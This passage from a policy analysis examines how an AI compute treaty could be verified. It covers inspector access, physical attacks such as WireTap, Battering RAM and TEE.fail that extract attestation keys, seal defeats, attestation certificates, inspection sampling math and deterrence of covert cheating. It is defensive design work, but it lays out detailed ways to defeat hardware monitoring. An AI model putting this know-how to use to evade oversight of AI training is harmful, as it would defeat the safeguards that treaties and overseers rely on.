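At facilities that matter to national security, the draft would replace some of this access with automated monitoring and allow stricter security when foreign inspectors do visit. The drafters expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. They hope this exception will make the treaty easier to accept, but they worry that other states will find the exception unfair.

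The exception also creates a problem for verification. The same document warns that current monitoring technology probably has flaws that chip owners could exploit, and that chips would therefore need continuous on-site monitoring or have to stay off until the technology matures. Yet the draft would reduce human presence at sensitive facilities, where a government could most easily hide forbidden work, even from its own citizens.

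In principle, if the technical body could not get enough assurance about such a facility, it could order the facility to switch off its chips. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so either could block an order aimed at its own military.

Harack and colleagues are as demanding about hardware as the MIRI draft, and would have both parties inspect it and keep monitoring it. But they try to keep each side from seeing the other's code, data or models except under the strict controls of a neutral facility. If governments mainly fear losing those secrets, they should find this easier to accept than the MIRI draft. It would do less to reassure a government that mainly fears sabotage, because the rival's inspectors would still learn where the machines are and how they are connected.

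### The official position in late 2026

The governments that would have to grant this access have not publicly discussed whether they would. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

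In November, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The White House had not yet published its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026) appeared.

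None of these reports mentions verification, inspection or a limit on computing. News reports can omit part of an official text, but a promise to admit foreign inspectors to data centers would have been hard to overlook. An incident channel doesn't need such a promise, because each government decides what to report.

Outside experts don't expect much more soon either. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, though he thought talks could help build confidence. MIRI also concedes that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

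The most specific commitment so far concerns weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Verifying compliance would require access to some of the most secret systems either country has. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort.

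## What tests show about hardware in its owner's hands

If governments keep foreign inspectors out, a verifier has to rely on devices that stay in the owner's building, where the owner can open them. Researchers have tested how well several kinds of devices, including server processors, seals and instruments for measuring nuclear warheads, resist tampering under those conditions. The owner can usually defeat them, although most of the tested devices were not designed to resist their owner.

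### Three attacks on server memory

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules that plug into the same circuit board. A TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, so someone intercepting it on the way to memory should learn nothing useful. In 2025, three research projects tested this with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

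WireTap, a project at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a passive interposer to attack SGX, an Intel TEE that protects individual programs. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand and that the attacker needs physical access to the server. The researchers obtained the key that signs the server's attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says this took under 45 minutes and that Intel's own verification software accepted the forged attestations.

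Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. Their interposer cost less than 50 euros and interfered with the signals, which gave them access to memory that the TEE should have protected. The attack worked on both Intel and AMD servers. According to KU Leuven, an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard, perhaps through maintenance staff, and leaves no trace. An inspector who examined the server later would therefore find no sign of the attack.

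TEE.fail matters most for a treaty because it works on current hardware. WireTap and Battering RAM had worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on servers with the newer DDR5, using equipment a hobbyist could assemble for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as an owner already does.

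The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the highest trust level that Intel's checks assign. With that key, they could sign reports for software running without protection. According to the forum post, they forged a report with nonsensical software measurements, and it still passed at the highest level. A verifier that compares the measurements with those of the approved software would reject that report, but anyone with the key could just as easily enter the approved measurements.

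The result for AMD was narrower. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can reach them, while AMD uses a separate security processor on the chip to sign its reports. On AMD machines, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software inside a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer of the kind cloud customers rent). An owner with such a key could impersonate the approved software but could not forge AMD's report about it. This suggests that keeping the attestation key out of external memory helps. It is not a complete defense, because other researchers have extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of these processors through firmware flaws. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) note in *AMD SEV-SNP* that this also made forged reports possible.

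The forum post says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says three. Presumably neither figure includes the months of preparation. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anybody had used the attack outside the laboratory. That is reassuring about ordinary crime but less so about states, which would have no reason to reveal their use of it.

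### Equal inputs, equal outputs

The three teams did not break the encryption algorithm. They exploited the way the processors use it. If *k* is the key, *a* the memory address and *m* the data, the encrypted result is

*c* = *E*ₖ(*a*, *m*).

The encrypted result depends only on the key, the data and the address, so under the same key, the same data at the same address always gives the same result. Suppose a memory location holds only "yes" or "no". An observer sees two meaningless patterns, but after learning once which one means "yes", the observer can read every later answer without knowing the encryption key. Many such observations can together reveal a secret key.

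The standard remedy is to include a number *n* that changes each time the processor writes to memory:

*c* = *E*ₖ(*a*, *n*, *m*).

Repeated data then looks different every time. However, the processor has to store all these numbers and prevent an attacker from putting back an old number together with its old data. If every 64-byte block needed an 8-byte number, a server with two terabytes of memory would use 250 gigabytes for the numbers. Fetching and checking them would also take time.

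Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption with each write but protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel switched to the simpler method to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the older version resisted this class of attack and that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons.

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair the encryption on existing processors with an update, so a proper fix requires new hardware. Software can compensate by mixing changing numbers into the data before the processor encrypts it. According to a news report quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's post, one version adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, which doubles the memory needed.

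Partial repairs have not lasted long. Intel and AMD issued fixes after BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, but the same researchers then built Battering RAM, which gets around them. Intel recommended an integrity mode on its newer processors for added protection against such attacks. This mode detects changes to memory, but TEE.fail only reads the data moving to and from memory, and the attack worked on the first generation of processors to offer the mode.

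Even perfect memory encryption would protect only one connection. Asad and colleagues also list attacks that disturb a chip's voltage or open its package, and a state could attempt any of them on a machine it owns.

### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are out of scope, meaning that their products were never meant to stop them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD does not plan to provide a fix. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. It pointed to a 2021 publication in which its engineers had already described the limits of the memory encryption.

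Asad and colleagues explain the reasoning in AMD's case. A cloud company usually runs the software that manages its customers' virtual machines and also houses the hardware. The TEE is designed to protect customers from a company that misuses the software, but it depends on the company not to tamper with the hardware. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers, because remote access is easier to abuse than physical access, and a cloud company caught attaching interposers to its own machines would lose customers.

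Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers' technical documents don't support this, but many buyers probably believed it. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain projects that used TEEs to avoid trusting the machines' operators.

A treaty verifier would repeat the blockchain projects' mistake if it relied on these products alone. The prover houses the hardware, so the verifier could trust an attestation only by assuming that the prover does not attack its own machines. The verifier cannot assume this, because it is trying to find out whether the prover is cheating.

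The makers' position also means that nobody has to repair the weakness. If treaty inspectors accepted any report with Intel's "UpToDate" status, they would accept the TEE.fail forgeries, and Intel would have broken no promise. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. A treaty organization could pay a chipmaker to develop a new product designed for a hostile owner.

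### An AI chip depends on its neighbor

Undeclared training would mostly run on AI chips, so their protection matters as well as that of the general-purpose processor beside them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied how NVIDIA protects its H100 chip. The protection is meant to withstand somebody who reads or alters the traffic between the processor and the AI chip, replaces the chip's firmware, or moves the chip to another machine, but not somebody who opens the package and probes the memory inside, where the data is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because its layers and connections are so densely packed.

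The H100 is therefore probably harder to attack physically than the server's main memory, which is designed to be plugged in and removed. However, NVIDIA's protection requires a TEE on the general-purpose processor. A protected virtual machine there configures the AI chip and holds the code and data before sending them to it. Gu and colleagues conclude that a breach of this virtual machine also undermines the AI chip's protection.

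Without opening an AI chip, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. It passed while their workload ran without any TEE protection. A treaty verifier would have received a valid report about one chip while another ran the workload.

### How many keys a state would need

An owner would need to steal a separate key for each server it wanted to misuse. The maker's certificate ties each key to one processor, so a verifier with a list of processors would notice if a hundred servers reported under the same identity.

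At the speeds reported for TEE.fail, this is a weak obstacle. In Gloria Z's example, the owner diverts 100 of 10,000 chips to forbidden work. The server that Gu and colleagues tested holds eight AI chips, so 100 chips would fill about 13 servers. If each took 15 minutes, the owner would need

13 × 15 minutes = 3 hours and 15 minutes.

Obtaining keys from all 1,250 servers would take about 13 days of uninterrupted work. A real operation would be slower than a practiced laboratory demonstration, but even if each server took ten times as long, a state could prepare the 13 servers in less than a working week.

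The maker can revoke a stolen key, but only if it learns of the theft. The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that issued fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its revocation lists, so verifiers with the new version should reject the fakes. The sample verification tool that came with the bot still accepted them because it used an old copy of the list. Intel could revoke the key because the researchers had disclosed the theft, but a state would use its stolen keys in secret.

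The estimated cost of the equipment fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, which also matters for hardware that has not been built yet. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably open protective enclosures, but they still hope that opening each one will be expensive. Estimates of that cost could be equally far off until someone seriously tries to do it cheaply.

Still, the three attacks exploited memory modules that anybody can unplug. If the memory were in an enclosure with sensors, like those on banks' security modules, an attacker would at least have to open it first. The tests are strong evidence against using today's TEEs in an unguarded building, but much weaker evidence about enclosures designed to resist tampering.

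### Seals

If opening a server leaves no trace inside, a seal on the outside might still show that somebody opened it. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open it and then close or replace it well enough to pass the usual inspection.

Attackers have very often defeated seals in tests. In 1997, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 kinds of seal they studied, using quick, cheap, low-tech methods. Some of these seals were in use for critical purposes. More expensive seals were not reliably better. The researchers thought that small changes to a seal or how people used it could often improve it considerably.

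Safeguards inspectors have since acquired better seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency long relied on a metal seal that inspectors had to remove and send to headquarters for examination, but it has developed a replacement that they can check on site. It also uses electronic seals that pass light through a loop of optical fiber and record each time the loop opens. The old result is therefore a poor guide to how often the best current seals fail. But an electronic seal stores its log in a device that the owner can reach, so the log depends on the same kind of protection as an attestation key.

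A data center is also a difficult place for seals because its machines need frequent repair. At Meta's rate, 100,000 AI chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. Even if only one in ten required opening a sealed enclosure, the verifier would have to send its own people to apply five or six new seals every day or trust the owner's technicians to do it.

### Electronics that two rivals could trust

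Nuclear disarmament experts have worked on a closely related problem since the 1990s. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but its full reading would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. They therefore connect the detector to an information barrier, a device that analyzes the reading and shows only a simple result, such as a red or green light. The host must be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that a green light comes from the actual measurement.

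The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. Britain and Norway began a project in 2007 in which they jointly designed an information barrier from simple parts, so that neither had to accept the other's finished device.

Even if both sides design the device together, they must still decide who keeps it between inspections. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host will not want it to leave, because it might contain secret data, so the inspector cannot take it home and dismantle it. One answer is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the copies taken apart are clean, the one in use probably was too when the inspector chose it. This check cannot detect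 what the host does to that copy later while alone with it.

In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a radiation-measuring device for warhead inspections, built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and its makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. It can sort radiation readings, but AI workloads run on chips with tens of billions of transistors.

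Dismantling random copies also works poorly for AI chips, because nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical. A clean result for one chip is therefore weak evidence about any chip still in service.

To examine an H100, an inspector would also need to know its correct design. Gu and colleagues used patents, public documents and intercepted messages between components to try to reconstruct how the chip's security works. NVIDIA's sources conflict on which of two internal processors performs attestation, and the researchers could not determine which account was right. A treaty could require NVIDIA to show inspectors the design, but the American government would probably be especially reluctant to let a Chinese inspector see it. Even with the full drawings, nobody could confirm that a particular finished chip matched them without destroying the chip.

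Together, the warhead projects suggest that rivals may be able to trust a very simple device if they know its whole history, but they offer little support for trusting a complicated device that its owner has held unsupervised for months.

### Certificates for a guarded building

Cloud customers have a similar problem, because an ordinary attestation does not show where the machine is. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, points out that the report looks the same whether the server is in a major cloud provider's data center or in a garage. After the attacks of 2025, several groups tried to link each report to a location where interposers are unlikely.

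Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, use a second security component, a trusted platform module, for which the cloud provider issues a certificate. Their design links the module's report to the TEE's report. If an attacker combines a report from a machine in a garage with one from a machine in the cloud, the two don't match. The researchers tested the design on Intel servers at Google Cloud.

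This shows that the provider recognizes the machine, but the verifier must still trust the provider not to tamper with it. Rezabek and colleagues call the data center a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because a provider that attacked its own hardware would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, is simpler. Every processor with one of the major TEEs has a unique identification number. The organization that owns the machines signs a certificate for each number, and the verifier checks that the number in the attestation matches a certificate. The check takes about five milliseconds. A key stolen from a processor outside the organization fails this check because the manufacturer tied that key to a different number. The organization can also withdraw a certificate immediately, without waiting for Intel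 or AMD.

Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the organization's own machines, leaving the organization responsible for its own security. Under a treaty, however, the organization itself is the possible attacker. It could issue accurate certificates for all its servers, then open 13 of them and take their keys. Every number would match, because the machines would be where the certificates placed them.

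A commercial provider's concern for its reputation would not help much if its own government ordered it to cooperate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* mentions national security letters, which the US government uses to demand records while forbidding the recipient to disclose the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Demanding records is very different from ordering a provider to install interposers. According to the forum post, a hardware attack in a large data center would also be hard to conceal, since many people would have to take part and get past the guards, but in a state's own facility those people and the guards would all work for the state.

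The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate effort with a similar name, comes closer to what a treaty needs. Several independent organizations keep a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may see a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve each new entry. Sakurai criticizes this as expensive compared with TEE Anchor, but the expensive part is valuable for a treaty because somebody other than the owner has seen the machine.

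The two ideas could be combined. Inspectors would watch each server being installed, and the treaty organization would sign the certificates instead of the owner. If somebody later opened a rack without explanation, the organization could withdraw the certificates for the servers in it. A remote verifier could then check in milliseconds that a report came from a server on the inspectors' list. This would be a cheap and useful supplement to physical control but could not replace it. The inspectors would know only that nobody had tampered with the server when it was installed, and the owner would need just 15 minutes alone with it to tamper with it later.

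### A result that would change the verdict

For hardware now on the market, the evidence favors Cankaya's position that a verifier cannot rely on an AI server's reports if the owner can open the server unobserved. The most useful evidence against this position would come from a public contest in which independent teams tried to extract the keys from a protected AI server running at full power, or disable its restrictions, without setting off the tamper response. The teams would get the complete design, many spare units and the kind of equipment found in a national laboratory.

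A single failed attack would prove little. Even if 30 attempts on 30 servers all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 10 percent, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to sampled proofs. But a 10 percent success rate might be low enough for the verifier to notice the attacks. To get 13 usable servers, an owner would have to attack about 130 and would ruin about 117. In a data center with 1,250 servers, more than 9 percent would stop responding, and the verifier could demand to see them.

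This calculation assumes that the attackers do not improve with practice, but they probably would. The contest should continue after the first success to measure how long the second and tenth servers take. If the tenth still took a skilled team several weeks and the attempt usually left the server inoperable, self-protecting hardware could replace much of the guards' work against large-scale cheating. If it took 15 minutes, as with TEE.fail, the enclosure would have added cost but little protection.

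## Whether guarding must be continuous or inspections suffice

If an owner can steal a server's keys in 15 minutes, the safest rule is never to leave the owner alone with the server. But then someone has to guard every declared data center day and night for as long as the treaty lasts. It would be cheaper to let the owner come and go freely, with inspectors visiting now and then to look for signs of tampering.

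Researchers have proposed both inspections alone and inspections combined with continuous guarding. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumed that the owner would have unlimited access to its chips, and relied on inspecting a random sample of them afterwards. Cankaya also proposes random inspections, but only in a building where somebody continuously monitors who enters and what they touch.

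### What deters a state that fears exposure

Both proposals depend on the owner's fear of exposure. The idea of a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but fears being caught, comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell (2010, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*) studied parties who distrust one another but want to compute something together from their private data. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed either that everyone would follow the procedure, perhaps while snooping, or that a cheater would stop at nothing. Protecting against the second kind of party was usually too slow to be practical. Aumann and Lindell instead assumed a covert adversary and guaranteed that the other parties would have at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor, of detecting any attempt to cheat.

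The method resembles a hardware inspection. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With three copies, and a second safeguard set to match, a cheater has at least a 50 percent chance of being caught. With ten copies, the chance is about 90 percent.

Whether 50 percent is enough depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. By the condition introduced earlier, which Cankaya also uses, cheating does not pay if

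probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Suppose a state values a forbidden model at 10 units and expects 30 units of harm if exposed, from sanctions, lost trade and a rival that stops holding back. Inspections deter this state if the probability of detection is above 10/30, or one third.

This calculation assumes that the state keeps the model even if inspectors catch it. Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition requires that a detected cheater learn nothing, since a bank robber who may keep the money has less reason to stay honest. If inspectors catch the state before it finishes the model, and can stop the work, the state gains only when it escapes. The probability of detection *d* then has to satisfy

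30*d* > 10(1 − *d*),

so it need only exceed one quarter.

The timing of detection matters more when the model is worth more. If the model were worth 40 and the state could keep it after being caught, inspections would not deter the state, because it would lose only 30 even if exposure were certain. Inspections that could catch the state in time to deny it the model would deter it if their chance of success were above 57 percent.

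Nobody knows these values for a real government. Cankaya asks how much covert evasion would be consequential but does not answer. The condition is still useful because it shows that inspectors may not need to be nearly certain of catching a violation, and that no amount of inspection will help if the gain from cheating is large enough and the cheater gets to keep it.

### Many altered devices or one

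The earlier sampling calculation suggests that 300 thorough inspections would probably expose tampering with 1 percent of devices, but would very probably miss a single altered device among 10,000. Even if a one-in-three chance of detection were enough to deter a state, inspectors would need 41 inspections if 1 percent of devices were altered and 3,334 if only one in 10,000 was.

Undeclared training on a large scale usually requires altering many devices. In the earlier example, the owner needed keys from about 13 of 1,250 servers. If those 13 servers carried a lasting trace and inspectors examined one server in five, they would miss all 13 with a probability of about

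0.8^13 ≈ 5.5 percent.

Other violations need only one extra fiber or fake tap. Random sampling is unlikely to find either, but a site with ten pods has only ten main taps and ten sets of outgoing connections, so inspectors can check all of them on every visit. A small transmitter is harder to find because it could be inside any server.

### Shavit's chip inspections

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample. In his plan, software built into each AI chip saves a fingerprint of the chip's memory at random times, on average once every ten days. During training, the memory holds part of the model, so the fingerprint links the chip to a particular training run. The owner keeps records of each run, and inspectors can check these records against the fingerprint. Inspectors pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with a register, read the saved fingerprints and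 look for signs of tampering. They treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt.

If a fraction *q* of the chips hold an incriminating fingerprint, the number of inspections needed to find one with probability *P* is

*n* = log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *q*),

which is the sampling formula solved for *n*. In Gloria Z's example, the owner diverts 100 of 10,000 chips for about four months. Some 95 percent of the diverted chips would save at least one fingerprint in any 30 days, so *q* is about 0.95 percent. If the treaty forbids all undeclared training, roughly 240 inspections spread over the four months would catch the owner with a probability of 90 percent.

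Shavit considered a worldwide total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations. Detecting the run within 30 days of its end, with 90 percent probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. He assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

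This staffing estimate is encouraging, but it allows only about two hours to inspect each chip. If a convincing check took a week, the same program would need more than 4,600 inspectors.

Shavit also suggested sending the sampled chips to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors would not have to enter the data center. However, the inspectors would then learn nothing about the room's wiring, and the owner would choose when its own staff unplugged the server.

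The inspections would miss many older chips because they lack the necessary security features. Shavit also expected to exempt some chips used for other work, such as climate modeling, because he knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from training. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the owner submits to monitoring.

### What inspectors can find

Sampling works only if inspectors can recognize an altered device. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited access could defeat a chip's protections, but argued that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. The Battering RAM attack on server memory is a counterexample, since its developers say it leaves no trace. It worked on general-purpose processors with removable memory, so Shavit may still be right about AI chips, whose fastest memory is sealed inside the package.

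If a fraction *p* of devices are altered and inspectors recognize an altered one with probability *r*, the chance that *n* inspections find at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

With 1 percent of devices altered and 300 inspections, the chance of finding at least one altered device falls from 95 percent when *r* is 1 to 78 percent when it is one half, and to 26 percent when it is one tenth. If the owner can always hide alterations from a given kind of check, *r* is zero for that check and repeating it is useless.

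MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes several levels of inspection. In the lightest, inspectors look at the equipment and take measurements from outside, which interrupts little or no work. They could inspect most of a data center's pods this way but would find only blatant violations. The verifier can make its own devices easier to check by embedding the electronics in clear resin filled with reflective particles. If it has recorded the particles' positions, it can recognize an imitation by its different pattern. The resin helps detect only tampering that occurs after manufacture.

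Weak inspections can also create false confidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that smugglers showed non-working replicas of AI servers to a manufacturer's auditors in 2025. One defendant has pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Counting labeled boxes proves very little, so inspectors should choose the servers themselves, switch them on and have each chip answer a new challenge with its own key.

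Opening a server reveals much more, including undeclared storage drives that could help an owner evade memory tests. The server has to stop running, but even if each inspection took one out of service for a full day, 300 inspections a year would reduce the capacity of a 1,250-server site by less than 0.1 percent. The owner would lose more if each stoppage interrupted a large training job, though operators already plan for frequent hardware failures. Finding enough skilled inspectors is probably the bigger problem.

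X-rays can reveal differences between a component and a known good example. Electronics makers already use this method to find counterfeit parts. Inspectors would usually have to open the server first, so the downtime would be at least as long. They would also need a known good example that both sides accepted. An X-ray would not establish that an advanced chip was free of malicious circuits.

Destructive examination leaves the hardware unusable. MIRI assumes a price of $4 million per rack, so taking apart ten racks could cost $40 million. If 1 percent of racks were altered, examining ten would give only about a 10 percent chance of finding an altered one. It makes more sense to take apart cheap components that would be especially good hiding places.

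MIRI is unsure whether even destructive examination favors the inspectors, but suspects it would deter many attackers. Once hardware is in a foreign laboratory, the inspectors have practically unlimited time to examine it, and the owner cannot know what they might find. The owner can practice tampering on replicas, but cannot test that tampering against the laboratory's methods or predict which components will be examined if the choice is truly random.

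To protect confidentiality, Shavit would let the owner remove storage and other sensitive parts before a chip travels to the inspection site. The owner could also remove an undeclared drive at that point, unless somebody watched the server being unplugged.

### What happens between visits

Even a perfect inspection reveals only what is there on the day. If visits come at random times, on average every *M* days, the chance that at least one falls within a violation lasting *t* days is

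1 − *e*^(−*t*/*M*).

If inspectors visit at random times, on average once a month, the chance of at least one visit during a training run of about 116 days is about 98 percent. Stealing the keys of 13 servers at the speed of the TEE.fail attack takes 3 hours and 15 minutes, and the chance of a visit during that time is less than half a percent. Weekly visits would raise it only to about 2 percent. If the theft leaves no trace, later inspections will not find it, and the owner can keep using the keys for years.

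Whether inspections suffice depends on how long the evidence of a violation lasts. Thousands of undeclared chips would stay in place for the whole training run, so occasional visits are a good way to find them. A secret key needs continuous protection, because a single lapse is enough to compromise it permanently.

An extra fiber is an intermediate case. It has to be connected while the owner uses it, but the 24 hours' notice in MIRI's draft treaty would give the owner ample time to remove it. Surprise visits help, but even an unannounced inspector needs a few minutes to get from the gate to the rack, and that might be all the time the owner needs. Inspectors who live near the site and have the right to walk straight in would be more effective, but their role would be close to that of guards.

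Seals can partly cover the time between inspections. If opening a rack breaks a seal, even a few minutes of tampering leaves evidence for the next inspector to find. But the owner has weeks to replace the seal, and seals have performed poorly in laboratory tests. A verifier who relied only on seals and monthly visits would have to assume that the owner's experts could not copy the seals.

Cameras record what happens, so inspectors can watch it later. For a site with 100,000 chips, the earlier estimate was five or six openings of sealed equipment a day. If each took half an hour, one inspector could watch all the relevant video, which would be less than three hours a day. The video would also have to show that nobody opened anything at other times, which software could help to check. If a technician's back blocked the camera's view, the video would not reveal much about what the technician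 was doing inside the server.

Combining a seal with a camera is better than using either alone, because the owner has to defeat both in the same intrusion. If each missed 20 percent of intrusions and their failures were independent, only 4 percent of intrusions would get past both. But the failures might well be related, since an owner can practice defeating the two together on a replica. The camera also needs its own protection, because it is in the owner's building.

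This is why MIRI and Cankaya want continuous physical monitoring as well as inspections. MIRI's optimism about catching evasion applies specifically to guarded facilities, and MIRI says it is based on a three-week research effort. Neither source shows that human guards would catch much more than well-protected cameras and unannounced visits would. The case for guards is strongest where the owner could do lasting damage in minutes and leave no evidence for the next inspector to find.

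### Telling a fault from cheating

An inspector who finds a broken seal still has to decide whether it indicates tampering, because a technician may have knocked it loose. A hash may fail to match because a stray particle flipped one bit in memory. Finding these anomalies is useless if the owner can always blame a malfunction.

The condition for deterrence can include this problem. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors find an anomaly when the owner cheats, and *a* the probability that they then succeed in attributing it to cheating. The condition becomes

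*d* × *a* × cost of being caught > expected gain.

In the earlier example, the gain was 10 and the cost 30. With excellent inspections, *d* might be 95 percent. If investigators accept the excuse of a malfunction four times out of five, the expected cost is only

0.95 × 0.2 × 30 = 5.7,

and cheating pays. They would have to identify cheating correctly at least 35 percent of the time to deter the state. If the excuse always works, *a* is zero and even perfect inspections deter nobody.

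Treating every anomaly as a violation would be no better. Cankaya warns that false alarms would soon destroy the agreement, and cites the mistaken American assessment of Iraq's weapons as a case of escalation on ambiguous evidence. He wants the parties to test the system first to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

The parties could set a limit on broken seals and silent chips, as they would on disagreements in the sealed room, but this limit would miss small violations. Suppose a site normally has ten unexplained faults a year, and the parties agree to investigate if there are 18 or more. If faults occur independently, an honest owner would reach that number in about 1.4 percent of years, and an owner whose cheating added five more faults a year would reach it in only about 25 percent. A limit can expose a large operation, but inspectors still need to look into individual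 faults at the places where one altered device would matter.

Physical evidence can make it harder to give false excuses. An owner who says that a chip failed should have to hand it over for joint examination. If the owner blames a mismatched hash on a stray particle, the parties can repeat the calculation, since a particle is unlikely to cause the same error twice. Cankaya suggests making the optical components that control the flow of data easy to swap, so that inspectors can take a suspicious one to a laboratory immediately.

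The treaty could also attach consequences to a fault without deciding who caused it. After an unexplained gap in a camera's recording, inspectors might check every server in its view, and the treaty organization might withdraw those servers' certificates until the checks were finished. An honest owner would lose some working time, while a cheater would lose most of what it hoped to gain from the gap. If tampering might leave no trace, the owner would also have to replace the keys or the servers.

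A state that detects cheating must also convince others. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in Aumann and Lindell's basic model, the honest party cannot prove to a judge that anyone cheated. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Public exposure should also make being caught more damaging, so a lower probability of detection could be enough to deter cheating.

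Digital evidence under a treaty could work in much the same way. If the owner has signed two contradictory records, anyone can check the signatures. A broken seal doesn't prove that the owner broke it, because the inspector could have done so. Both sides would therefore want witnesses at each inspection, and perhaps a recording that neither side could alter alone.

### Trials that would settle the question

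MIRI expects states to want a working prototype that experts have tried to defeat before they trust such a system. Cankaya's design has not yet been built. A useful trial would use a hall of real servers and a team of attackers with months to prepare. In each round, the attackers would alter some of the devices, or none, and inspectors would look for alterations without knowing how many there were. The trial would compare visual checks, disassembly, X-rays and destructive examination by how often each finds an alteration, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long it keeps the servers out of use. If inspectors found all of 60 independent alterations, the parties could be 95 percent confident that inspectors would miss fewer than about 5 percent of similar ones.

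Another trial should test changes that the attackers can reverse. The attackers would connect and remove hidden links, or open servers briefly, and inspectors would give 24 hours' notice of their visits, one hour's or none. Some rounds would use only seals and cameras between visits, and others would add guards. If inspectors caught nearly as many intrusions without the guards, a treaty could do without a permanent human presence. If brief intrusions regularly went unnoticed until guards were added, guards would have to watch access at all times.

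The organizers would also need to run the hall for several months without any cheating, to learn how often seals break and chips stop responding by themselves. They could then mix real faults with disguised attacks and ask investigators to tell them apart. If the investigators usually failed, the owner could reliably pass off tampering as a fault, however good the inspections were.

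## Controlling the people who reach the hardware

Guards at a data center protect a server only after it arrives. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 security experts, warns that attackers can tamper with servers, cables, cooling or power equipment before they are installed. Under a treaty, the suspected cheater buys the servers, so it could order an altered one and have it delivered with valid papers. The treaty would therefore need rules about who handles each server from manufacture to destruction.

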